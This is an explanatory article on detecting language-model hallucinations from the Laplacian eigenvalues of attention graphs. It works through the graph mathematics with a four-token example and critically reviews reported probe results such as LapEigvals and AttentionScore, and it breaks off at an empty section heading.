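# Laplacian eigenvalues of attention graphs as features for detecting hallucinations

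## Attention maps, graphs and Laplacians

Laplacian eigenvalues of attention graphs are numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internals to predict whether its answer is wrong. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, components called attention heads assign weights to it and the tokens before it, which set how much information flows in from each. The weights of one head form a square table called an attention map. This table also describes a graph, a set of points with weighted links between them. Mathematicians have long summarised a graph's shape by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) fed these eigenvalues to a small classifier and reported that it detected wrong answers better than earlier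 attention-based methods.

### What counts as a hallucination

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that "hallucination" first meant text unfaithful to a source document, in research on summarisation, and now means false or arbitrary content of any kind. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, include both senses and apply the word to fluent, confident output that is incorrect, unverifiable or unsupported by the input.

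Neither definition is practical for labelling thousands of answers, so the experiments use a cruder one. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions from datasets with known answers, then had a second model, gpt-4o-mini, sort the results into hallucinations, non-hallucinations and a "rejected" class for refusals and unclear cases. Every incorrect answer counted as a hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses nearly the same scheme and drops abstentions before scoring. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) applies the term to software agents, where a hallucination is a tool call that looks well formed but has an invented function name, a wrong parameter or a schema violation.

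These detectors predict whether a judge model or a benchmark would mark a response as wrong. A response that repeats a popular misconception gets the same label as one that contains an invented date, although it is far from clear that the two mistakes affect attention in the same way. Each response also gets a single label, however many claims it contains.

### Why read a single forward pass

The most direct way to detect a guess is to ask the same question again. Semantic entropy, a method by Farquhar and colleagues, samples several answers to one question, groups the answers that entail each other, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in a group. In an example from Kossen and colleagues, a model that has learned the capital of France answers Paris, Paris, Paris (entropy 0), while a model that has not might answer Naples, Rome, Berlin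 (entropy log 3, about 1.1).

Detecting hallucinations by generating several responses works well but takes a lot of computation. Kossen and colleagues say it typically requires 5 to 10 generations per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian estimator that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but it still requires repeated generation. Checking an answer against a search engine or database also adds overhead. In *LLM-Check* (2024), Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues criticize earlier detectors mainly for needing several responses or large databases, and claim that their own methods are up to 45 and 450 times faster than other baselines.

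A forward pass, which is one run of a text through the network, already produces the attention weights, so a detector that reads them doesn't need a second answer. It does need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a text interface. Evidence from a single pass is also not always as good as evidence from repeated generation. Li and colleagues found that repeated generation on Llama-3.2-3B consistently took more compute, and that the extra compute was less worthwhile for question answering than for reasoning and code.

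### From attention map to graph

For each pair of tokens *i* and *j*, a head computes a raw score *s*ᵢⱼ that measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. A softmax then turns each row of scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i.$$

Row *i* contains the attention weights that token *i* gives to itself and to earlier tokens, and these weights sum to 1. The model generates text from left to right, so a causal mask sets the entries above the diagonal to zero to keep tokens from attending to later ones. Each head in each layer produces one such map. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps, which contain about 20 million non-zero weights for a text of 200 tokens. The maps must therefore be reduced to a much smaller summary, preferably one whose size does not depend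 on the length of the text.

An attention map records only weights. The head's output at token *i* is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by row *i* of the map. A token with a large weight but a tiny value vector therefore contributes very little to the output, and features computed from the map alone don't capture this.

A map for four tokens is small enough to work through by hand:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

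Token 1 can attend only to itself. Token 3 puts 0.5 of its attention on token 1, and token 4 puts 0.6 on token 2.

Read as a directed graph, A has an edge from token *i* to token *j* with weight *A*ᵢⱼ, and the diagonal entries are self-loops. Most of classical spectral graph theory, however, assumes undirected edges. Noël obtains them by averaging the map with its transpose, *W* = (*A* + *A*ᵀ)/2. Under a causal mask only one of the two entries for a pair can be non-zero, so each undirected edge carries half the attention that the later token gives the earlier one. Without the self-loops, the example becomes

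$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.35 & 0.25 & 0.10\\ 0.35 & 0 & 0.15 & 0.30\\ 0.25 & 0.15 & 0 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.30 & 0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This step loses no information if the order of the tokens is known. Doubling the entries of *W* below the diagonal gives the corresponding entries of *A*, and the diagonal of *A* follows because each row sums to 1. Keeping only the eigenvalues does lose information, because they stay the same under any reordering of the tokens.

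### The Laplacian and the Fiedler value

The degree of a token is the total weight of its edges, *d*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ. In the example the degrees are 0.70, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.45. With these on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, the graph Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & -0.35 & -0.25 & -0.10\\ -0.35 & 0.80 & -0.15 & -0.30\\ -0.25 & -0.15 & 0.45 & -0.05\\ -0.10 & -0.30 & -0.05 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

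Dropping the self-loops did not change the Laplacian here. As von Luxburg explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), a self-loop adds the same amount to *D* and to *W*, so it cancels. She also warns that there is "no unique convention" about which matrix is called the Laplacian, and usage varies in the hallucination literature too. The matrix above is the symmetrised Laplacian. The detector of Binkowski et al. (2025) uses the directed Laplacian, a lower-triangular matrix with different eigenvalues and a different meaning, which Binkowski et al. (2026) link to tokens that receive a large share of the attention.

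An eigenvalue of *L* is a number λ for which some non-zero vector *v* satisfies *Lv* = λ*v*. The symmetrised Laplacian of the example has the eigenvalues 0, 0.464, 0.787 and 1.149. They add up to 2.4, the sum of the degrees, because the eigenvalues of *L* always sum to its trace. *Graph Signal Processing* (2019) lists this rule among the Laplacian's properties.

The meaning of these numbers comes from an identity in von Luxburg's tutorial. Give every token *i* a number *f*ᵢ. Then

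$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The right-hand side is large when strongly linked tokens have very different numbers. It is 0 when every token has the same number, which is why the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, assigning 1 to every token in one piece and 0 to every token in the other also makes it 0, so a second eigenvalue is 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected pieces.

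The second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler value, is the smallest possible weighted sum of squared differences across edges when the numbers assigned to the tokens sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. The first condition rules out the trivial solution, in which every token gets the same number. The Fiedler value is small when the graph nearly splits in two. A real attention graph never splits completely under an ordinary causal mask, because softmax gives each token a nonzero weight on every earlier token. In the example, the Fiedler value is 0.464. It would be 0.8 if the four tokens shared the same total weight evenly among all six edges, so the example graph is less balanced than that but still far from splitting.

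The vector that achieves the minimum, roughly (0.19, −0.14, 0.66, −0.71), shows how to split the graph into two weakly connected groups. A common rule, which *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) describes, separates tokens with positive entries from those with negative entries. This groups token 1 with token 3 and token 2 with token 4. The grouping fits the rows of *A*, in which token 3 attends heavily to token 1 and token 4 to token 2. The split also cuts the heaviest edge in the graph, between tokens 1 and 2, but their entries are both close to zero, so that edge adds little to the quantity being minimized.

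### Bottlenecks and the Cheeger inequality

The Fiedler value doubles when every weight doubles, so it depends on the scale of the weights as well as the shape of the graph. Normalising by the degrees removes the dependence on scale. The normalised Laplacian is *D*^(−1/2) *L* *D*^(−1/2). Its smallest eigenvalue is again 0, and the spectral gap is the distance from 0 to the next eigenvalue. For the example, without self-loops, the gap is about 0.974.

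A bottleneck has a definition of its own that does not involve eigenvalues. Take a group of tokens *S*, add up the weight of the edges that leave it, and divide by the sum of the degrees inside *S* or outside *S*, whichever is smaller. The lowest ratio over all possible groups is the conductance φ of the graph. Four tokens allow seven splits, and the lowest ratio belongs to {1, 3} against {2, 4}: edges of total weight 0.65 cross, the smaller side has total degree 1.15, and φ is about 0.565. With hundreds of tokens nobody can try every split, and computing φ exactly is NP-hard. The Cheeger inequality offers a way round:

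$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \;\le\; \text{spectral gap} \;\le\; 2\phi.$$

The right half of the inequality is easy to see. If little weight crosses some split, we can assign one number to all tokens on one side and another number to all tokens on the other. Only the edges that cross the split then add to the weighted sum of squared differences, so the sum is small and the second eigenvalue must be small too. The left half takes more work. Given an assignment that makes this sum small, we can order the tokens by their numbers and consider each place to divide them. Tokens joined by strong edges have similar numbers, so at least one division cuts little weight compared with the weight on either side. A small second eigenvalue therefore guarantees a bottleneck.

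For the example, the inequality places the gap between 0.16 and 1.13, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The inequality is more informative when the gap is small. A gap of 0.01, for instance, forces φ below 0.142. Self-loops matter again here because they cancel in *L* but not in the degrees used to normalise it. With the self-loops of *A* left in, the same split has a conductance of 0.394 instead of 0.565, so two groups can compute different gaps for the same attention map if only one of them removes self-loops.

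The inequality is a theorem about undirected graphs, but the link between bottlenecks in attention and wrong answers is a hypothesis. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) present it as one, suggesting that hallucinations may come from a disturbance of information flow. The inequality doesn't directly support their features, because they use the largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian and the inequality concerns the second-smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric one. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) apply the inequality to a graph in which every token appears twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver of attention. They argue that the opposite failure is just as possible, in which attention spreads so thinly that nothing relevant stands out and the gap is large.

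### Scores, probes and the uses of labels

Most papers in this field report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common hallucinations are. But it tends to overstate how useful a detector will be in practice, where someone has to pick a threshold and accept the false alarms. Li and colleagues found overall AUROCs on Llama-3.2-3B from about 0.57 to 0.75 for two detectors that read hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer.

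A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on a model's internal features together with labelled answers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The labels can record something other than whether the answer was right. Kossen and colleagues train their probes to predict whether semantic entropy is high, which requires extra samples during training but no answer key.

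A training-free score is a number that comes straight from the model's internals, with no fitted weights. The Fiedler value of one layer is an example. "Training-free" does not mean "label-free", though, because labelled answers can enter at several points:

- The sign, meaning whether a high value counts as evidence for a hallucination or against one. Reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Dahlem and colleagues compute their features without labels but need a modest labelled set to fix the sign, which in their experiments flips between two datasets, HaluEval and MedHallu.
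- The layer, and often the head or the statistic as well. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) contains a typical recipe: average the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, layer by layer, and keep whichever layer did best on validation data.
- The threshold above which an answer gets flagged. The same recipe tunes one for every layer.
- The weights that combine many features into one score, which is where a probe spends most of its labels.

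Noël's method fits no weights, but it uses held-out data to choose the statistic, layer, direction and threshold. Four statistics, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two directions give 256 candidates, even before counting thresholds. On 100 labelled examples, 20 of them hallucinations, an uninformative score would typically have an AUROC within about 0.07 of 0.5, but the best of 256 such scores would have a considerably higher one. Such a detector therefore needs test data that was not used for these choices, just as much as a trained probe does.

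## 2024 to early 2025: from a determinant score to Laplacian eigenvalues

The work on Laplacian eigenvalues grew out of AttentionScore, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in LLM-Check (NeurIPS 2024). For the hidden states of a layer, they computed the logarithm of a determinant, which measures the volume that the tokens' vectors span. AttentionScore applies the same operation to attention maps, where the calculation is much simpler because it uses only the diagonal.

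### AttentionScore

A causal mask makes an attention map triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, and those entries are also its eigenvalues. The diagonal entry *A*ᵢᵢ is the attention that token *i* gives to itself, so for a text of *T* tokens

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\det A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log A_{ii}.$$

AttentionScore averages this number over the heads of one layer. Softmax makes every *A*ᵢᵢ positive, so the logarithms are finite. Computing the score doesn't require decomposing a matrix.

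The four-token map *A* from the previous section has the diagonal 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. The product of these entries is 0.006, its natural logarithm is −5.116, and dividing by four tokens gives −1.279. This is the logarithm of 0.278, the geometric mean of the four self-attention weights. Token 1 always adds 0 to the logarithm because it can attend only to itself, and log 1 = 0.

The score ignores everything below the diagonal, even though the word "determinant" suggests a summary of the whole matrix. For example, token 4 gives 0.6 of its attention to token 2 and 0.2 to token 1, and swapping those two weights would leave the score at −1.279.

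Sriramanan and colleagues compute the score by feeding a prompt and its finished response through a model, which need not be the model that wrote the response. They found higher scores for hallucinated text. One example compares two versions of an article about the documentary *The Ballad of Big Al*, one with errors inserted. The mean log self-attention at a middle layer of Llama-2-7B was −5.42 over the tokens of the false title, "The Song of Big Al", and −5.85 over those of the correct title. These values correspond to self-attention of roughly 0.4% and 0.3%, so the score depends on small differences between very small weights.

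AttentionScore had a reported AUROC of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B on FAVA-Annotation, a set of responses in which people marked the errors. INSIDE, a method that compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, reached 0.590. However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the responses without hallucinations, AttentionScore detected only 15% of the hallucinated ones. It was also much weaker on summaries of news articles, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 for summaries by Llama-2-7B to 0.64 for summaries by GPT-4.

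The AUROC of 0.723 comes from layer 21, and Sriramanan and colleagues state that it is the best result over all layers. They chose that layer on the same 334 responses they used to measure the AUROC. With 32 independent layers that carried no information, the best would still reach about 0.57 on that many examples, so the choice of layer can't explain the whole result, but it probably inflates it. Performance also oscillated strongly from layer to layer. Layers 19 to 23 came close to the best result on Llama-2-7B, while very early layers could be best for judging single sentences within a longer passage.

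The best layer also depends on the subject of the question. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and made wrong answers by changing the correct numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B, AttentionScore detected the largest multiplication errors best in layer 31 (AUROC 0.86), but the largest date and word-count errors best in layer 16 (0.75 and 0.65). When they pooled the three subjects, the best AUROC fell to 0.60. Scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a cutoff chosen for one subject did not work for another.

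Papers disagree on whether a high or a low score suggests hallucination. Yeats and colleagues follow Sriramanan in treating a high score as evidence of it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* interprets the same quantity the opposite way. It takes consistently high self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its earlier reasoning, and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Both interpretations sound plausible, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

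The score also depends on the length of the text. Sriramanan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens so that long texts don't get extreme scores just because the sum has more terms. But later tokens spread their attention over more tokens, so their self-attention tends to be smaller. If every token spread its attention evenly, *A*ᵢᵢ would be 1/*i*, and the score would be −3.64 for 100 tokens and −4.32 for 200. That difference is larger than the difference between the scores of the two *Big Al* titles.

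Two results from Yeats and colleagues fit this pattern. Responses they cut off early scored higher than correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99 in the three subjects. Responses that repeated the answer several times with different numbers scored lower, with AUROCs between 0 and 0.13. Length is probably not the only cause, since repetition also changes which tokens attend to which. A detector that flags high scores would rate a long, contradictory response as safer than a correct one.

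### Constructing the directed Laplacian

In February 2025, Binkowski and colleagues posted the first version of their LapEigvals paper, which was published at the EMNLP conference that November. They credit Sriramanan with the shortcut of reading a triangular matrix's eigenvalues from its diagonal, and they applied it to the Laplacian of the attention graph.

A Laplacian needs a degree for each token, and in a directed graph each token has two. One is the total attention the token gives out, which is the sum of its row in *A* and always equals 1 because of softmax. If this were used as the degree, the Laplacian would be the identity matrix minus *A*. Its eigenvalues would be 1 − *A*ᵢᵢ (0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the example), so they would add no information beyond the self-attention weights.

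Binkowski and colleagues therefore use the attention a token receives, which is the sum of its column. They call this the out-degree because they draw each arrow in the direction information flows, from the attended token to the one that attends. The arrows in the previous section point the other way, so there the same sum would be the in-degree.

Early tokens have an advantage in a raw column sum, since more tokens come after them. To correct for this, Binkowski and colleagues divide by the number of tokens that can attend to token *i*, which is *T* − *i* + 1 including the token itself:

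$$d_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{ui}.$$

The calculation for *A* takes one line per token:

| Token | Column sum | Tokens that can attend to it | Mean received attention *d*ᵢ | Self-attention *A*ᵢᵢ | Eigenvalue *d*ᵢ − *A*ᵢᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the means on the diagonal of *D*, the directed Laplacian *D* − *A* is

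$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -0.7 & 0.1 & 0 & 0\\ -0.5 & -0.3 & -0.05 & 0\\ -0.2 & -0.6 & -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries −0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and 0. The entries below the diagonal affect the eigenvalues only through the column sums.

A little algebra makes the eigenvalues easier to interpret. For every token except the last,

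$$\lambda_i = \frac{T-i}{T-i+1}\,\bigl(\text{mean attention from later tokens} - A_{ii}\bigr).$$

Token *i*'s eigenvalue is positive when later tokens give it more attention, on average, than it gives itself. Token 2 gives itself 0.3, while tokens 3 and 4 give it 0.3 and 0.6, an average of 0.45. The difference is 0.15, which is multiplied by 2/3 to give an eigenvalue of 0.1. Token 1 can never have a positive eigenvalue, because its self-attention is always 1. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0, because no tokens come after it.

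The directed Laplacian can have negative eigenvalues, unlike an ordinary Laplacian such as the symmetrised one, because Binkowski and colleagues divide the received attention by a count but subtract the whole self-attention weight. Without the division, the eigenvalues would be 1.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the total attention each token receives from later tokens. The division also stops self-loops from cancelling. The number of zero eigenvalues doesn't equal the number of separate pieces of the graph, because the last token produces a zero in every map.

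The directed eigenvalues depend on how much attention each token receives but not on which other tokens it comes from, so different attention patterns can share the same eigenvalues. Suppose 0.1 of token 3's attention shifts from token 2 to token 1, and 0.1 of token 4's shifts from token 1 to token 2. Every row still sums to 1, and every column sum and self-attention weight stays the same, so the four eigenvalues do not change. But the shift weakens the links between the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and the Fiedler value of the symmetrised Laplacian falls from 0.464 to 0.408.

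### From eigenvalues to a probe

Each head gives one eigenvalue per token, but logistic regression needs the same number of features for every text. Binkowski and colleagues therefore sort the eigenvalues of each head and keep the *k* largest. For *A* with *k* = 2, these are 0.1 and 0, from tokens 2 and 4, so the value with the largest magnitude, −0.4, is left out. Sorting also discards the positions of the tokens, so the same feature can describe a word of the question in one text and a punctuation mark in another.

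They then join the lists from all heads and layers into one vector. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 32 × 32 × 100 = 102,400 features at *k* = 100. Their largest dataset has 10,000 questions, with 80% used for training, so features far outnumber labelled answers. To shrink the vector, they use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the features vary most, without using the labels. They keep 512 of these directions and train a logistic regression on them, giving extra weight to the rarer class.

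PCA and the regression's weighted sum are both linear, so the probe still depends on a weighted sum of the original 102,400 eigenvalues. It can give one head a positive weight and another a negative one, but it can't learn that an eigenvalue matters only when some other eigenvalue is high. Even 512 weights are a lot for the smallest dataset, TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions leave at most about 650 answers for training.

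Taking the *k* largest eigenvalues brings back some dependence on text length, which the division inside *d*ᵢ does not correct. The 100th-largest eigenvalue is near the bottom of the list in a text of 110 tokens but at the edge of the top quarter in a text of 400. A text also needs at least *k* tokens to have *k* eigenvalues. Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of *k* between 5 and 100 and reported the best one.

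To test whether the Laplacian adds anything, they built two other probes that use only the attention each token gives itself. AttnLogDet uses each head's log-determinant as a separate feature, whereas AttentionScore combines them. AttnEigvals uses the *k* largest eigenvalues of each attention map, which are the *k* largest weights that tokens give themselves.

| Feature set | Taken from each map | Value for *A* | Numbers per text with 32 × 32 heads |
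|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | Mean log self-attention, averaged over a layer's heads | −1.279 | 1, for a chosen layer |
| AttnLogDet | Log-determinant of each head | −5.116, or −1.279 per token | 1,024 |
| AttnEigvals | *k* largest self-attention weights | 1, 0.3 (*k* = 2) | 102,400 (*k* = 100) |
| LapEigvals | *k* largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian | 0.1, 0 (*k* = 2) | 102,400 (*k* = 100) |

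Comparing AttnEigvals with LapEigvals is sensible because they have the same number of features and use the same PCA and classifier. LapEigvals generally scored higher, but the setup may favour it because the attention maps cover the prompt as well as the answer, and the main prompt contains five example questions with answers before the question being tested.

The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the rows of those example tokens, so their self-attention weights are the same for every question in a dataset. Early tokens also tend to have the largest self-attention weights, since they have few others to attend to. Many of the features in AttnEigvals are therefore probably constants, which are useless to the probe. The directed eigenvalues of the example tokens, however, vary because they include the attention those tokens receive from the question and the answer. This difference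 could explain part of LapEigvals' advantage, so a prompt without examples would be a fairer test. Binkowski and colleagues tried two such prompts on TriviaQA, with at most 50 eigenvalues per head, and LapEigvals still scored 0.02 higher on both.

### The bottleneck hypothesis and the per-head tests

Binkowski and colleagues' argument for using a Laplacian starts from an analogy with random walks. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so we can read it as the probabilities for the next step of a walker moving between tokens. This makes the map a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current position. From token 4 in the example, the walker goes to token 2 with probability 0.6 and stays at token 4 with probability 0.1. Under a causal mask, the walker never moves to a later token, so every walk eventually ends at token 1.

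They combine this picture with research on graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph. These networks can lose information when messages from many nodes must pass through a few edges, and researchers have used the Laplacian to locate such bottlenecks. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that similar bottlenecks may cause hallucinations, but they don't specify what form these take or whether they should raise or lower the largest eigenvalues. Binkowski and two co-authors returned to the meaning of these eigenvalues in 2026.

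To test the hypothesis, they checked whether the eigenvalues differ between hallucinated and correct answers, and whether they differ in more heads than AttentionScore does. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Dividing the test statistic by the number of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer gives the feature's AUROC, so a significant result means that this AUROC is distinguishable from 0.5.

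For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the log-determinant differed significantly (p < 0.05) in 80% of the heads, and the ten largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian did in 91%. The percentage was higher for the eigenvalues in all 18 combinations of three models and six datasets. The gap ranged from one percentage point, for Phi-3.5 on SQuADv2, to 47 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions.

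If attention had nothing to do with hallucination, about 5% of valid tests would be significant by chance, or roughly 51 of the model's 1,024 heads. The log-determinant test alone found about 820, so self-attention almost certainly differs between the two groups. The percentages don't measure how large the differences are. With about 8,000 TriviaQA answers split roughly evenly, a head needs an AUROC of only about 0.513 to pass, and a head with that score would be useless as a detector. In a dataset as small as TruthfulQA, a head would need about 0.54 even with balanced classes, which may partly explain why fewer heads passed there (40% and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B).

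The comparison between 80% and 91% also favors the eigenvalues. Each answer contributes one log-determinant per head, but Binkowski and colleagues treated each of the head's ten eigenvalues as a separate example. The eigenvalue test therefore has ten times as many data points from the same answers, which lowers the AUROC a head needs to pass the test from about 0.513 to about 0.504.

The test also assumes that data points are independent, but ten eigenvalues from the same map are not. If all ten were identical, more than half of the heads with no real difference would pass at p < 0.05. Real eigenvalues differ, so the true rate must be lower, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages. Pooling can also make the eigenvalues look less useful, because it mixes the largest with the tenth-largest and may hide a difference that appears in only one of them. A fairer comparison would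 test one eigenvalue at a time, or average the ten so that each answer counts once.

Even a flawless test of this kind would provide little evidence about bottlenecks, because the eigenvalues would also differ between the two groups if hallucinated answers were longer or if the questions the model gets wrong were worded differently. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the bottleneck directly, for example by its conductance, or create a bottleneck and count the errors that follow.

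The tests are more useful as an argument for training a probe. They are two-sided, so a head passes whether its values are higher or lower for hallucinated answers. If the values are higher in some heads and lower in others, the differences partly cancel when AttentionScore combines the heads. This may be one reason AttentionScore stayed close to chance on these datasets even though most heads differed individually. A probe can give each head its own sign and weight, but training it requires labels.

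## 2025: what the first trained probes achieved

Training with labels greatly improved detection. Binkowski and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.889 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions for LapEigvals, the probe that uses the largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian. AttnEigvals and AttnLogDet, the two probes that use only each token's attention to itself, reached 0.843 and 0.842. AttentionScore, which involves no training, was close to chance at 0.532.

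If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.889 would catch roughly 53% of hallucinations while flagging 5% of correct answers. One with an AUROC of 0.843 would catch roughly 41% at the same false-alarm rate.

### How the experiments worked

The six question-answering (QA) datasets were TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions), NQ-Open (3,610), CoQA (5,928), TriviaQA (7,983), SQuADv2 (9,960) and the QA part of HaluEval (10,000). Three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, answered every question at sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. At 0.1 a model almost always picks its most probable next token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

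Binkowski and colleagues inspected the labels of several models by hand and chose gpt-4o-mini as the judge because it offered the best compromise between accuracy and cost. They discarded refusals and unclear answers, then trained the probes on 80% of the rest and tested them on the other 20%, with the same share of hallucinations in both parts. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones in most datasets, but TriviaQA was roughly balanced. A detector in actual use would also have to score refusals, which these experiments didn't test.

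This design is from the February 2025 version of the paper. According to an unsigned online summary of the later version, Binkowski and colleagues expanded the tests to five models and seven datasets, and LapEigvals came first on six of the datasets. In the summary, its AUROC for Mistral-Small-24B on TriviaQA is about 0.82, against about 0.77 for the best alternative. These figures are secondhand and rounded, but the lead of about 0.05 is similar to the one for Llama-3.1-8B.

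### Results on six datasets

The February version gives these AUROCs at a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | Probe | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AttnLogDet | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| | AttnEigvals | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | **0.833** |
| | LapEigvals | **0.830** | **0.874** | **0.827** | **0.791** | **0.889** | 0.829 |
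| Llama-3.2-3B | AttnLogDet | 0.700 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.789 | **0.795** |
| | AttnEigvals | 0.724 | 0.819 | **0.694** | 0.749 | 0.804 | 0.723 |
| | LapEigvals | **0.812** | **0.828** | 0.693 | **0.757** | **0.832** | 0.787 |
| Phi-3.5 | AttnLogDet | 0.745 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.755 |
| | AttnEigvals | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.850 | **0.802** |
| | LapEigvals | **0.821** | **0.836** | **0.826** | **0.795** | **0.872** | 0.777 |

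LapEigvals has the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations. It beats AttnEigvals by 0.028 on average. The lead is largest on CoQA, at 0.048 to 0.088, and is below 0.01 on HaluEval for two of the three models.

The difference between the two self-attention probes is much smaller. AttnEigvals beats AttnLogDet by only 0.007 on average, even though it can use up to 100 numbers per head and AttnLogDet uses one. More detail about how much tokens attend to themselves therefore adds little, and most of the improvement comes from the attention that tokens receive. Binkowski and colleagues similarly call the transformation to the Laplacian the crucial step.

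According to the LapEigvals paper, TruthfulQA was the only dataset where LapEigvals did not come first, possibly because the dataset is small or has imbalanced classes. The paper's table shows one more exception, NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B, where AttnEigvals was ahead by 0.001.

### Can a single run separate the probes?

Each AUROC in the table comes from training one logistic regression on one split of the data, so part of every difference is due to chance. TruthfulQA leaves at most 163 answers for testing, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 a standard error of at least 0.03, by a standard approximation. LapEigvals trails the best probe there by 0.004, 0.008 and 0.025, differences too small to be meaningful. NQ-Open has at most 722 test answers and a standard error of about 0.02, so the result with Llama-3.2-3B is a tie.

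The lead on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B is more reliable. With about 1,600 test answers, the difference of 0.046 would be about 3.5 standard errors if the two probes had been scored on separate answers. Both probes were scored on the same answers, which normally makes a comparison more precise.

LapEigvals' three losses on the Llama models do not recur at a temperature of 0.1, though the models gave different answers there. It now leads on TruthfulQA by 0.002 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.055 with Llama-3.2-3B, and on NQ-Open by 0.007 with Llama-3.2-3B. But it loses on SQuADv2 with Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 0.736 against 0.749 for AttnLogDet. Because the losses differ between the two temperatures, it would be a mistake to explain why the directed Laplacian fails on a particular dataset.

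Small differences between the probes are hard to trust for two other reasons. The paper mentions no separate validation data for choosing *k*, the number of eigenvalues per head, in the two eigenvalue probes. AttnLogDet also has no such setting, so it was tried in only one configuration, while each eigenvalue probe was tried with five values of *k*.

The probes also overfit to different degrees. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, AttnEigvals had an AUROC of 0.978 on the training answers and 0.723 on the test answers, while LapEigvals dropped from 0.911 to 0.787. The dataset is so small that a different split or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, could easily change the ranking of the probes. In their 2026 paper on attention sinks, Binkowski and colleagues re-ran the three probes with five-fold cross-validation, which averages results over five splits.

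### How many eigenvalues and which layers

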